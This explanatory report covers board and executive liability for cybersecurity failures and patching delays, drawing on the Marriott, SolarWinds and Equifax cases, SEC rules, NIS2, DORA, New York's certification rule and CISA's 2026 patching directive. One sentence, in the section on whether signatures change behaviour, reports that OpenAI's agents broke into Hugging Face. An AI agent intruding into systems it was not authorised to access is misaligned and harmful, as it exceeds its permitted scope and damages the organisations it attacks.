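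In Stone v. Ritter (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and divided it into two branches. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call "red flags".

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) showed that a shareholder's oversight suit could survive a motion to dismiss. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the company's board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the directors appeared to have made no effort to monitor the company's most important legal risk.

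Such wins are rare. In the Marriott ruling, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Will (2021) repeated Allen's remark that an oversight claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. One reason is that Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, even grossly careless ones, as Marriott and SolarWinds had both done. The exemption does not cover bad faith, so the shareholders had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties.

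Shareholders also had to make their case early. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so a shareholder who wants to bypass the board must give specific reasons why at least half of its members could not judge the matter impartially. The usual reason is that those directors would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must show this before questioning any witnesses, relying mostly on minutes and board papers, which seldom record a decision by directors to neglect their duties.

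Oversight suits that survive a motion to dismiss can lead to large settlements. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million after the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million after a judge refused to dismiss it.

Executives owe the duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of these suits, held that officers must watch for red flags within their area and report them upwards. A chief information security officer who hides a serious flaw from the board could therefore face a claim, though shareholders would again have to prove bad faith.

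### Marriott

At this stage a judge must accept the shareholders' specific factual allegations as true. According to Will's summary of those allegations, hackers entered Starwood Hotels' reservation system in July 2014. Marriott agreed to buy Starwood in November 2015 and completed the $13 billion purchase in September 2016. Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but did not order a specific check of Starwood's security.

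In February 2017, Marriott's chief information officer told the full board that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard or to encrypt card details from end to end. The consultancy PwC had recommended improvements, and management said it would make them. The board received its next update on the work a year later. In September 2018 staff received an alert about an unusual database query, and on 30 November Marriott announced a breach affecting up to 500 million guests.

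A St. Louis firefighters' pension fund sued the directors and several executives. Will rejected each of its arguments.

| The pension fund's argument | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The board bought Starwood without checking its security | The fund sued more than three years after the purchase, which was too late |
| The board had no proper reporting system | The board and its audit committee received regular updates and used outside experts |
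| The board ignored red flags about Starwood | The reports described weak security, not lawbreaking, and management said it was fixing the problems |
| Marriott told its customers too late | Marriott learned on 19 November that hackers had reached personal data, and announced the breach 11 days later |

The fund raised its first argument, perhaps its best, about ten weeks after the three-year deadline. It had asked Marriott for documents in January 2019, well before the deadline, but Will held that a request alone did not pause the three-year period. As a result, no judge decided whether directors who call cybersecurity their greatest risk may buy a $13 billion company without checking its security.

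Will accepted that the repairs at Starwood were probably too slow in hindsight. But they were still an attempt to fix the problems, and the directors had no reason to doubt that managers were carrying out PwC's recommendations. A federal court had treated Home Depot's directors similarly in 2016, when shareholders complained that the retailer was taking too long to fix its data security.

The British data protection regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million over the attack for breaking European privacy law. This did not help the fund's case, because nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors knew about the violation and let it continue.

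### SolarWinds

SolarWinds' directors did much less to oversee cyber risk than Marriott's and still won in court. The company sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks that needs access to its customers' systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in routine Orion updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. This shows that fast patching depends on trusting the supplier. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

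According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), SolarWinds's full board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. Two committees shared responsibility for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the board on it. One received a briefing in February 2019 and added cybersecurity to its written duties two months later, but a follow-up discussion planned for January 2020 never took place. The company had been using the password "solarwinds123" since at least 2017, and an outsider told its technology staff about the password in November 2019.

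Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock found that this record was "far from ideal" but did not show bad faith. The first branch failed because the committees were real, and one of them had met and discussed the subject. Poor reporting from a committee to the board does not amount to having no system. The second branch failed because nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it. The February briefing did not count as a red flag because it described a general danger and the company's success in handling it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

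Directors take a legal risk when they receive bad news and do not act on it. The members of the SolarWinds committee would have faced more risk if they had heard about the password and done nothing than they did having heard nothing. Together, the two rulings seem to give directors a reason to avoid bad news, but the Marriott case is good evidence that a board does not need to ask fewer questions to protect itself. Marriott's directors received plenty of bad news, and the records of it helped them because they also showed managers responding.

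### Business risk and breaking the law

Both judges distinguished between taking a business risk and breaking the law. A board that decides how much to spend on protection against criminals is taking a business risk. Making such decisions is the board's job, and judges are wary of second-guessing them after harm occurs. But a board has no right to choose to break the law, however profitable that might be. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under safety regulations, and their boards had failed to monitor whether the companies complied.

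The Delaware Court of Chancery noted that plaintiffs must connect the directors' conduct to the harm from a hack. Vice Chancellor Glasscock was unsure whether they could do so when the company was the victim of a crime by outsiders. No Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for directors' failure to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might justify it.

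These cases therefore depend largely on which rules count as law. The payment card standard that Starwood neglected did not count, because banks and card companies impose it by contract. The New York Stock Exchange's cybersecurity guide did not count either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had issued guidance in 2018 on how companies should disclose cyber risks, but the guidance did not cover how to manage them. Federal consumer law does require reasonable security, but the Marriott complaint failed to show that the directors knew the company fell short of that requirement.

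A board can accept business risk when it sets a patching limit, but it can't knowingly break the law. Suppose directors approve a 30-day limit for critical patches after reading a paper on the costs and dangers, and attackers get in on day 20. The decision may look foolish, but it was a business judgement, so the directors are almost certainly safe from damages. If a binding regulation requires the company to patch within 14 days and the directors knowingly approve 30 because fines are cheaper than staff, they have chosen to break the law, and the charter's exemption doesn't protect them. An executive can sign a risk acceptance for a delay that is only a business risk, but not for one that breaks the law.

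One can reasonably object to drawing the line here. Glasscock himself described cybersecurity as "mission critical" for online service providers, the phrase courts had used for food safety at Blue Bell. A software company's customers depend on its security at least as much as Blue Bell's customers depended on safe ice cream. Yet its directors face less legal danger, mainly because legislators have written detailed rules for food and not for software. Judges are badly placed to work out the right security budget, so their caution is understandable, but it makes directors' duties depend on how quickly legislators act.

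### Equifax

In 2017 the credit reporting company Equifax lost data on about 147 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software it used in a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. A patch for the flaw already existed. Investigations by Congress and federal agencies established how the breach happened.

| Date in 2017 | Days since the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
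| 7 March | 0 | Apache releases the patch |
| 8 March | 1 | The Department of Homeland Security alerts Equifax |
| 9 March | 2 | Equifax's security team emails more than 400 staff, ordering them to patch within 48 hours |
| 10 March | 3 | Outsiders probe Equifax's systems for the flaw |
| 15 March | 8 | Equifax scans its network and fails to find the vulnerable website |
| 13 May | 67 | Attackers begin the intrusion in which they steal the data |
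| 29 July | 144 | Equifax discovers the intrusion after replacing an expired security certificate |
| 30 July | 145 | Equifax takes the website offline |
| 7 September | 184 | Equifax tells the public |

The order to patch within 48 hours was strict even by the standards of 2026, and it came nine weeks before the attackers began the main theft. But the developer who knew that the website used Struts was not on the email list, and nobody checked that the people responsible had installed the patch. The scan might have caught the mistake, but it missed the flaw. A slide stating that the company had ordered all critical patches within two days would have been accurate but useless to directors, because it would not have shown whether the patches were installed.

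Outsiders were also searching for the flaw on day 3, long before AI models could write exploits. A company that cannot tell whether its staff carried out a patching order will be exposed however quickly attackers act.

Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with federal regulators, states and consumers. Investors who said it had misled them about its security settled for $149 million. The derivative suit over the directors' and executives' conduct settled for $32.5 million, about 4% of the minimum total for the other two settlements. A company's legal exposure after a breach can therefore be far larger than its directors'.

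The derivative settlement offers little guidance on what directors owe, because no court decided whether Equifax's directors had acted in bad faith and because the company is incorporated in Georgia, not Delaware. Under the reasoning in the Marriott and SolarWinds cases, the failure to verify the patch looks like carelessness by staff. A 2015 internal audit that found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities would be more useful to a plaintiff. If directors read such an audit and did nothing, they would have ignored a warning about their own company, which is what the second branch requires.

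### What companies must tell investors

Since 2023, SEC rules have required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. The US attorney general can allow a reporting delay for national security or public safety.

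The other rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to describe in its annual report how its board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible and explain how that committee learns about the risk. The company must also describe management's role and relevant expertise. Foreign companies listed in the United States have similar obligations.

Neither rule requires a company to publish how long it takes to install patches. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, so a company could leave a thousand such flaws unpatched and have nothing to report on Form 8-K. The rules therefore give investors little direct information about how exposed a company is before it installs patches.

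Item 106 may still matter for the oversight duty. It does not require a board to receive cyber reports, but a company that described quarterly briefings its board never had would be making a false statement to investors, which securities law prohibits if the statement is material. SolarWinds had told its shareholders that a committee monitored its cyber policies. If a company with a similarly passive committee made a more specific claim today, and its directors knew the claim was false, shareholders could allege lawbreaking as well as poor oversight.

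In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of making misleading statements about security. It did not sue any of the outside directors. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, leaving what Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) calls a narrow slice of fraud claims. Those claims concerned a statement on the company's website about its security practices. The judge also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls, which would have let the agency police companies' security as well as their statements about it.

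The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November the SEC dropped the rest of the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision was an exercise of its discretion and should not be read as a position on other cases. The dismissal may relieve CISOs, but it left the remaining fraud claims undecided.

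In January 2026, SEC Chair Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, which includes the cybersecurity disclosure requirements of Item 106 (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In April, five trade associations asked the agency to rescind its cyber disclosure rules (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda had suggested the milder step of simplifying Item 106 (Mondaq, *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*). The SEC was also considering a petition to abolish the incident-reporting requirement (SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025).

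Critics of that requirement argue that early disclosure can help criminals while a company is still repairing its systems. In 2023, for example, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its own victims had not reported the attack. The argument is stronger against the four-day deadline than against Item 106, which requires only a yearly description of who oversees what.

In September, Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as a possible topic of a coming proposal. The SEC's November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not amend Item 106. Both cyber rules therefore appear to have still been in force in early December. If the SEC repeals Item 106, shareholders will lose one of the few ways to connect a board's neglect of cyber risk to a breach of the law.

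### Do official warnings make directors easier to sue?

Legal commentary in 2026 often suggested that directors who had been warned about AI would find it harder to defend themselves after an attack. McManus and Pollard, for example, argued that boards will be judged on whether they required faster patching and updated disclosures, and that boards with no record of discussing these steps face greater liability. They were writing about the new models, but their argument seems even stronger when the warning comes from the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

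The SolarWinds ruling is the closest thing to a test of whether official warnings about AI could support an oversight claim, although it came four years too early to involve frontier AI. The shareholders cited many warnings about cyber attacks from government agencies and private companies. Glasscock said that ignoring industry warnings was presumably bad practice, but that it did not show the directors had failed in bad faith to oversee SolarWinds in particular. By that reasoning, an official warning about AI would be much more useful for showing that directors managed a risk poorly than for showing that they acted in bad faith.

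| What shareholders may need to show | How much a public warning helps |
|---|---|
| The directors knew the general danger had grown | A lot, if the minutes record that they discussed the warning |
| The company had no reporting system | A little, because total silence becomes harder to excuse, but one working committee may be enough |
| The directors ignored a red flag about their own company | Little by itself, because the warning does not describe the company's systems |
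| The company broke the law and the directors knew | Not at all, unless the warning also tells them that the company is violating an existing rule |
| The directors knew they were neglecting their duty | A little, if they also made no attempt to respond |
| Their neglect was sufficiently connected to the attack | Not at all |

A warning makes an attack easier to foresee, so it is most useful for showing that directors were careless, but the charter's exemption covers carelessness.

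Suppose a company's board discusses the Treasury's warning in May 2026. The CISO reports that 40 internet-facing servers lack critical patches and promises to fix them by July. The directors never check, and in August attackers get in through one of the servers. This case resembles Marriott, and the directors would probably win a lawsuit over their oversight even though they had discussed the warning.

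At the second company, the CISO reports the same 40 servers, says that leaving them open violates a binding security regulation, and asks for money to fix them. The directors refuse, don't ask for an alternative, and never discuss the subject again. Shareholders would have a strong claim after an attack, but they would hardly need the Treasury's warning to make it, because the CISO's paper already shows what the directors knew about their own company and the law.

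The warning could matter indirectly if it prompts directors to ask for such a paper, which would then go into the board's records. Shareholders can demand those records, and Marriott's shareholders obtained roughly 3,000 pages. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, largely to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes those documents more important to both sides. McManus and Pollard are right that records can protect a board, provided the records show that someone followed up.

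Courts could also become stricter. Will wrote that corporate governance must evolve as cyber risks grow and the law develops, and Glasscock excused 26 months of silence partly because SolarWinds was newly listed and dealing with the pandemic. A board that did not discuss cybersecurity for three years after April 2026 would have a weaker excuse. But few boards are likely to be so passive, since many CISOs say they update theirs regularly. An examiner's letter about a bank's own overdue patches would also be much better evidence than a general warning, because it concerns that bank specifically and may cite a binding rule.

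A public warning is more likely to help people suing the company than shareholders suing its directors. Customers suing for negligence do not have to prove that directors acted in bad faith, and their case may depend partly on whether the company could have foreseen the attack. Some of the customers' claims against Marriott survived an early challenge in federal court, although the shareholders' suit failed in Delaware.

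No suit or ruling from 2026 appears to have directly tested the argument about directors. The nearest cyber case is a derivative suit concerning UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, which a Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund brought in 2024 (Potter, 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). In August 2026, *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' allegation that directors had ignored oversight risks for years. The alleged risks included security lapses before the attack on the company's Change Healthcare unit (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

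That attack took place in February 2024, before the official warnings about Mythos, so those warnings have no bearing on what the directors knew beforehand. The suit may still have a better chance than those against Marriott's and SolarWinds' directors. Federal rules require health companies to protect patient data, so the shareholders can point to a law. They also allege that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing, which is a more traditional oversight claim.

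A November suit against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is about AI but not cyber attacks. Shareholders allege that the directors ignored signs that the company was training models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Their case, too, is built around lawbreaking. Lawyers at Akerman noted in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the oversight duty to a failure of AI governance.

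A direct test in court will take time. The SolarWinds ruling came 21 months after the company discovered its breach, and the Marriott ruling took almost three years. At the SolarWinds pace, even a breach discovered in April 2026 would not lead to a ruling until January 2028.

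## Laws that require approval or a signature

Delaware judges ask only whether directors made an honest attempt at oversight, but some lawmakers and regulators specify what boards and executives must approve or sign. Two European Union laws, the NIS2 Directive for critical sectors such as energy and health and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, require boards to approve cybersecurity arrangements. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies requires the chief executive and the CISO to sign a yearly statement. None of the three requires a board to approve individual patches. Boards approve policies and limits, and executives are accountable for the gaps they know about.

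| | NIS2 | DORA | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The management body | The management body | The highest-ranking executive and the CISO sign; the board oversees |
| What they approve | The company's measures for managing cyber risk | The whole framework for managing technology risk, including the risk tolerance and budget | A statement that the company materially complied with the regulation, or that it did not |
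| How often | Not stated | Review at least once a year | By 15 April each year |
| Evidence | Policies and audit results, if the regulator asks | Dated approvals, recorded exceptions and a list of accepted risks | Records supporting the statement, kept for five years |
| Penalties | Company fines, liability under national law and, in some cases, a temporary ban on the chief executive | Set by national law, and able to reach individual board members | No fixed amount; the regulator weighs factors such as good faith and harm to consumers |

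EU lawmakers use the term "management body" because boards take different forms in different countries.

### Approval under NIS2

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, mainly covers medium-sized and larger organisations in critical sectors. It sorts them into "essential" and "important" entities. A large electricity company is essential, while a large carmaker, which the British bill would ordinarily leave out, is normally important.

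Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires a company's management body to approve its measures against cyber risk and oversee how managers carry them out. Members of that body must also take training so that they can identify risks and judge the company's practices. The UK's Cyber Governance Code of Practice asks for much the same, but it is voluntary.

Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive lists ten groups of measures, including backups, supplier security and encryption. One group includes vulnerability handling but sets no deadline in days. The measures must be appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the likelihood of incidents. A board that approved a 30-day patching limit in 2024 therefore can't assume the limit is still appropriate now that AI models can write exploits within hours. But the directive sets no schedule for renewing the board's approval,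 so a board could leave the old limit in place for years before anyone challenged it.

Article 20 also requires member states to make sure that management bodies "can be held liable" when the company breaches Article 21. DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for their members, but the directive sets no fine for individuals and leaves national law to decide who can bring a claim and what they must prove. For a company classed as an essential entity, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so an electricity company with €3 billion in turnover could face a fine of €60 million. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%.

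### Suspending a chief executive

The best-known power in NIS2 is the temporary ban on a chief executive. *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star* (Constantin, 2026) notes that regulators can bar a chief executive without a conviction, but they have to take several steps before they can ask for a ban.

Suppose a regulator finds that the electricity company has no working process for patching its control systems. It orders the company to fix this, and the company does not. The regulator then sets a final deadline. If the company misses it, the regulator can ask the relevant authority or court to ban the chief executive from managing the company. The ban ends once the company does what the regulator required, and the executive has the right to a fair hearing and a legal remedy.

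The ban is therefore a way to make a company comply with an order. It does not punish an executive for a past breach, and a chief executive who obeys the first order will never face it. Public bodies are exempt, and the ban applies only to essential entities, so it does not cover the carmaker's chief executive. It is also limited to people who manage the company at chief executive or legal representative level, which normally excludes the outside directors who approved the patching policy.

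The regulator's earlier orders may matter more in practice because they can include time limits. NIS2 has no general patching deadline, but a regulator can impose one on a particular company.

### Which countries have adopted NIS2

NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies in a member state only once that state has put it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 17 October 2024. The European Commission sent formal notices for missing it to 23 of the 27 member states, all except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. In May 2025 the Commission sent a further warning to 19 governments, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026).

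Most of the others have since caught up. Bird & Bird's *European Cybersecurity Regulatory Update* cited Germany and Portugal as examples of faster progress around the start of 2026. By early July 2026, the Commission had taken the four remaining countries, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the EU's Court of Justice (Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026)). Ireland still had only a draft bill. Spain's ministers had approved a draft in January 2025, and France had included the directive in a broader critical infrastructure law that was not yet fully in force.

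The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reported that the Commission asked the court to impose a lump sum and daily penalties on all four countries. Governments may therefore pay penalties over NIS2 before many companies do. There appears to be no published case of a chief executive suspended under the directive. It would be early for one, because in at least 23 countries the national law is about two years old at most, and a suspension comes only after a company has defied its regulator more than once.

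The rules could also change. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments meant to make NIS2 clearer, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. For now, a company that operates in several countries has to work out which version of the duty applies to each subsidiary's board.

### Digital providers under NIS2

The European Union has more detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. The management bodies of these businesses must give the security policy formal, dated approval and review it at least once a year and after significant incidents or changes in risk.

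These companies must install patches "within a reasonable time". They may skip a patch if its disadvantages outweigh the security benefit, but they must document and justify the decision, take other protective measures and accept the remaining risk. The management body can accept that risk itself or leave it to managers who have the authority, as long as the management body receives adequate reports.

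Unlike a fixed deadline, "reasonable time" gets shorter as attackers get faster. But the term is vague, so a company may learn what was reasonable only when a regulator investigates after an attack.

### How DORA reaches patching

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. It is a regulation, so it binds them directly without national laws, and they follow its risk management rules instead of those in NIS2. A French bank's directors therefore had a binding duty while French lawmakers were still putting NIS2 into national law.

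Article 5 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk. The management body must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk, set the budget, approve internal audit plans and keep its own knowledge up to date. The Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* says this responsibility is not totally new for boards but calls DORA a deep change. The change is largely in how detailed the duties are. DORA requires the board to set a risk tolerance and pay for staying within it, while a board under NIS2 could approve a set of measures in one meeting.

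The European Union has issued a technical standard that connects this responsibility to individual patches. Consider how it would work at a bank:

1. The board sets a tolerance. It decides, for example, that no internet-facing system should carry a critical flaw for more than ten days.
2. The board approves the security policies, which must show the date of approval and provide for recording exceptions.
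3. Managers write a patching procedure with deadlines and a way to escalate any deadline they cannot meet.
4. Staff scan the systems behind critical services at least weekly and check that repairs have worked.
5. If a flaw still leaves more risk than the board's tolerance allows, whoever holds that role under the bank's rules must decide whether to accept it. The bank records the reason in an inventory.
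6. At least once a year, the bank checks whether each reason still holds.

A director who wants to know what the bank has left unfixed can ask for the inventory in step 5. Unlike a green light on a slide, it lists the risks the bank has accepted and the reasons for accepting them.

The chain has two weak points. The standard requires the board to formally approve policies, but the deadlines belong in a procedure, so a board could approve a policy that says "install patches promptly" without ever seeing the number of days allowed. The yearly review is also far too slow for exposed systems. If a bank accepted a flaw in January, the review would not require it to reconsider until the following January, even if a working exploit appeared in February. Firms must separately monitor changes in the threat, and their security policies must take material changes into account. A bank would struggle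 to argue that Claude Mythos Preview and its successors were not a material change.

Member states set the penalties and must give regulators the power to apply them to individual members of the management body, subject to conditions in national law. Regulators must also publish final penalty decisions, normally with the names of those responsible. Publication might harm an outside director who sits on several boards more than the fine would. Regulators can withhold a name if publishing it would be disproportionate.

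### New York's annual filing

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) covers companies that operate under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. By 15 April each year, a company must file one of two statements about the previous calendar year, signed by both its highest-ranking executive and its CISO.

The signers can certify that the company "materially complied" with the regulation, but they need enough data and documents to show that it did. Or they can acknowledge that it did not comply. The company must then name every section it failed to meet, describe how badly it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them.

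JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains why the second option matters. Under the earlier rule, a company that found any gap could not certify compliance for that year, no matter how small the gap was or how quickly the company fixed it. Almost any large bank will have at least one gap in a year, so the earlier rule gave executives a reason to overlook small failures.

The regulation requires companies to "timely remediate vulnerabilities," prioritizing the most dangerous. Companies must also run automated scans of their systems and, at least once a year, hire or assign testers to attack them from inside and outside. Like the EU's rules, the regulation sets no deadline in days for fixing vulnerabilities, whereas the US government's rule for its own agencies does.

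The board has a smaller role than under DORA. It must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, review management's reports regularly and confirm that management has provided sufficient resources. The CISO sends it a written report at least annually, including plans for fixing material weaknesses. But a senior officer can approve the company's security policy instead of the board, and no director has to sign the filing.

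The signers have to judge whether the company "materially" complied. Suppose a bank installed 3,970 of its 4,000 critical patches on time. If the other 30 were a few days late on isolated machines, it could probably certify. If one of them was seven months late on a server full of customer records, the signers should seriously consider filing an acknowledgment instead, even though the bank installed over 99% of the patches on time.

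An acknowledgment is uncomfortable to file because it gives the regulator a signed list of the company's own violations. If the directors see the list and do nothing, it could also give shareholders suing in Delaware the evidence of known lawbreaking that the Marriott and SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked. Certifying falsely is still riskier. When the department sets a penalty, it considers whether the company acted in good faith, whether it cooperated, whether it gave misleading information, and how far the board took part in the violation.

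### Two New York enforcement cases

Under the earlier version of the rule, the department penalised companies over both signed certifications and slow repairs. In 2021 National Securities, a brokerage licensed to sell insurance, agreed to pay $3 million after attackers broke into employees' email accounts. It had certified compliance for a year in which it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The rule allowed an alternative if the CISO approved it in writing, but the company had no such approval.

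The First American Title Insurance case is more relevant to the delay between finding a flaw and patching it. A flaw in the company's own software let anyone read other customers' documents by changing a number in a web address. The company's testers found it in December 2018, but staff recorded it as less serious than it was. The company did not fix it until May 2019, after a journalist contacted it. It settled with the department in November 2023 for $1 million, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

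In both cases the company paid, not the executives. The First American case also shows the limits of approving a policy. The company had a process for ranking and repairing flaws, but one flaw was ranked wrongly, which gave staff a reason to wait. A board that had approved that process would not have known the documents were exposed unless someone told it about the flaw.

### One late patch under each law

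Suppose a patch for a payments server is 20 days past the company's own deadline because installing it would break a connection to a supplier. The three laws lead to different paperwork, but none automatically sends the decision about the patch to the board.

| Law | What the company must do | Must the board decide? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, digital providers | Document the reasons, add other protection and accept the remaining risk | No, if an accountable manager accepts the risk and the board receives adequate reports |
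| DORA | Escalate the missed deadline; if the risk exceeds the tolerance, accept it formally and list it with a justification | Only if the firm has given the board that role |
| New York | Repair flaws in order of risk, then decide at the end of the year whether the delay was a material failure | No, but the CISO must promptly report material issues to the board or senior officers |

This division of work is sensible, but it lets a company satisfy the law while its board knows little about the worst cases. To prevent that, a board can set its own reporting rule, such as requiring that it be told about any critical flaw on an internet-facing system whose fix is more than ten days late.

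### Do signatures change behaviour?

Critics of these laws argue that they mostly produce paperwork, and the strongest evidence for this comes from small companies. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agencies, explains that an owner who is also in charge of cybersecurity must sign the form in both signature spaces. It says 92% of the association's members qualify for a limited exemption, which removes the section on fixing vulnerabilities. Many owners therefore sign twice, but neither signature covers patches.

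The chief executive of a large company, such as a bank, cannot personally check thousands of servers and has to rely on statements from subordinates. If each of them relies on someone else, the chief executive's signature may add little assurance. National Securities lacked a basic protection even though it had a signed certificate.

The best evidence for personal liability comes from British banking. Peers cited its rules when they proposed making executives personally liable. Since 2016 senior bankers have had defined responsibilities, and regulators can fine them for failing to take reasonable steps. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms reported that the regime had improved behaviour. However, they were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

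The authority also used this power in 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a disastrous move to a new computer system. He had not made sure that the bank's main technology supplier was ready. The case is a warning to anyone who plans to sign based on a supplier's assurances, but it does not show whether other executives became more careful. To test that for cyber risk, a study would need to compare repair times before and after a liability rule took effect.

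Incidents can change executives' priorities without any such law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. American companies then competed to hire CISOs, according to Constantin, and some CISOs now earn more than a million dollars a year. Yet cybersecurity spending was forecast to rise by only 6% in 2026. A company can promote its CISO and still have too few security staff to install patches, so the budget duties in DORA and the New York regulation may do more good than the signature requirements.

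The critics are probably right that approval alone changes very little, as when a board covered by NIS2 approves a policy once and files the training certificates. Their criticism applies less to DORA's inventory and New York's acknowledgment, because both require a company to write down what it has not fixed, and a regulator can check on it a year later. Personal accountability seems likely to work best when the person signing has such a list and the money to fix what is on it.

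New York will soon be able to gather evidence on this question. In the filing due on 15 April 2027, which covers 2026, chief executives and CISOs will have to state whether their companies fixed vulnerabilities promptly during the year Mythos arrived. If the department published how many companies admitted that they had not, and how many of those had caught up by the following April, that evidence would be better than any now available.

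## The US government's three-day patching rule

European and New York lawmakers mostly left companies to decide how quickly to install patches, but the US government has set deadlines in days for its civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs those agencies' cyber defences, told them to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and said the least dangerous could wait. Few private companies have to follow the rule, but any board can use the same method to decide which repairs its managers may postpone.

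### Whom the directive binds and what it replaced

CISA issued the rule as a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. The directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), exempts national security systems and certain systems that the military and intelligence agencies operate.

The directive revoked two older ones, according to ExecutiveGov. The first, from 2019, dealt with serious flaws on internet-facing systems. The second, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. Agencies had two weeks to fix most listed flaws, and six months for those numbered before 2021. They had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according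 to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

CISA (2026) gave AI as a reason for the change, saying in its announcement that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch's release and an attack. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically on a large scale. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA also linked the directive to an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before.

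AI is also the reason CISA let agencies postpone so much patching. Britain's NCSC had predicted a "patch wave" a month earlier, and an agency that treats every flaw as urgent during such a wave will fix some of the worst ones late.

### The four tests and the deadlines

An agency sets the deadline for each flaw by answering four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
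2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
4. Does a successful attacker gain total control of the affected software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every numbered flaw, so the agency only has to know which of its own systems face the internet. That is hard for an organisation with thousands of servers, and CISA now requires agencies to identify and label all their internet-facing systems.

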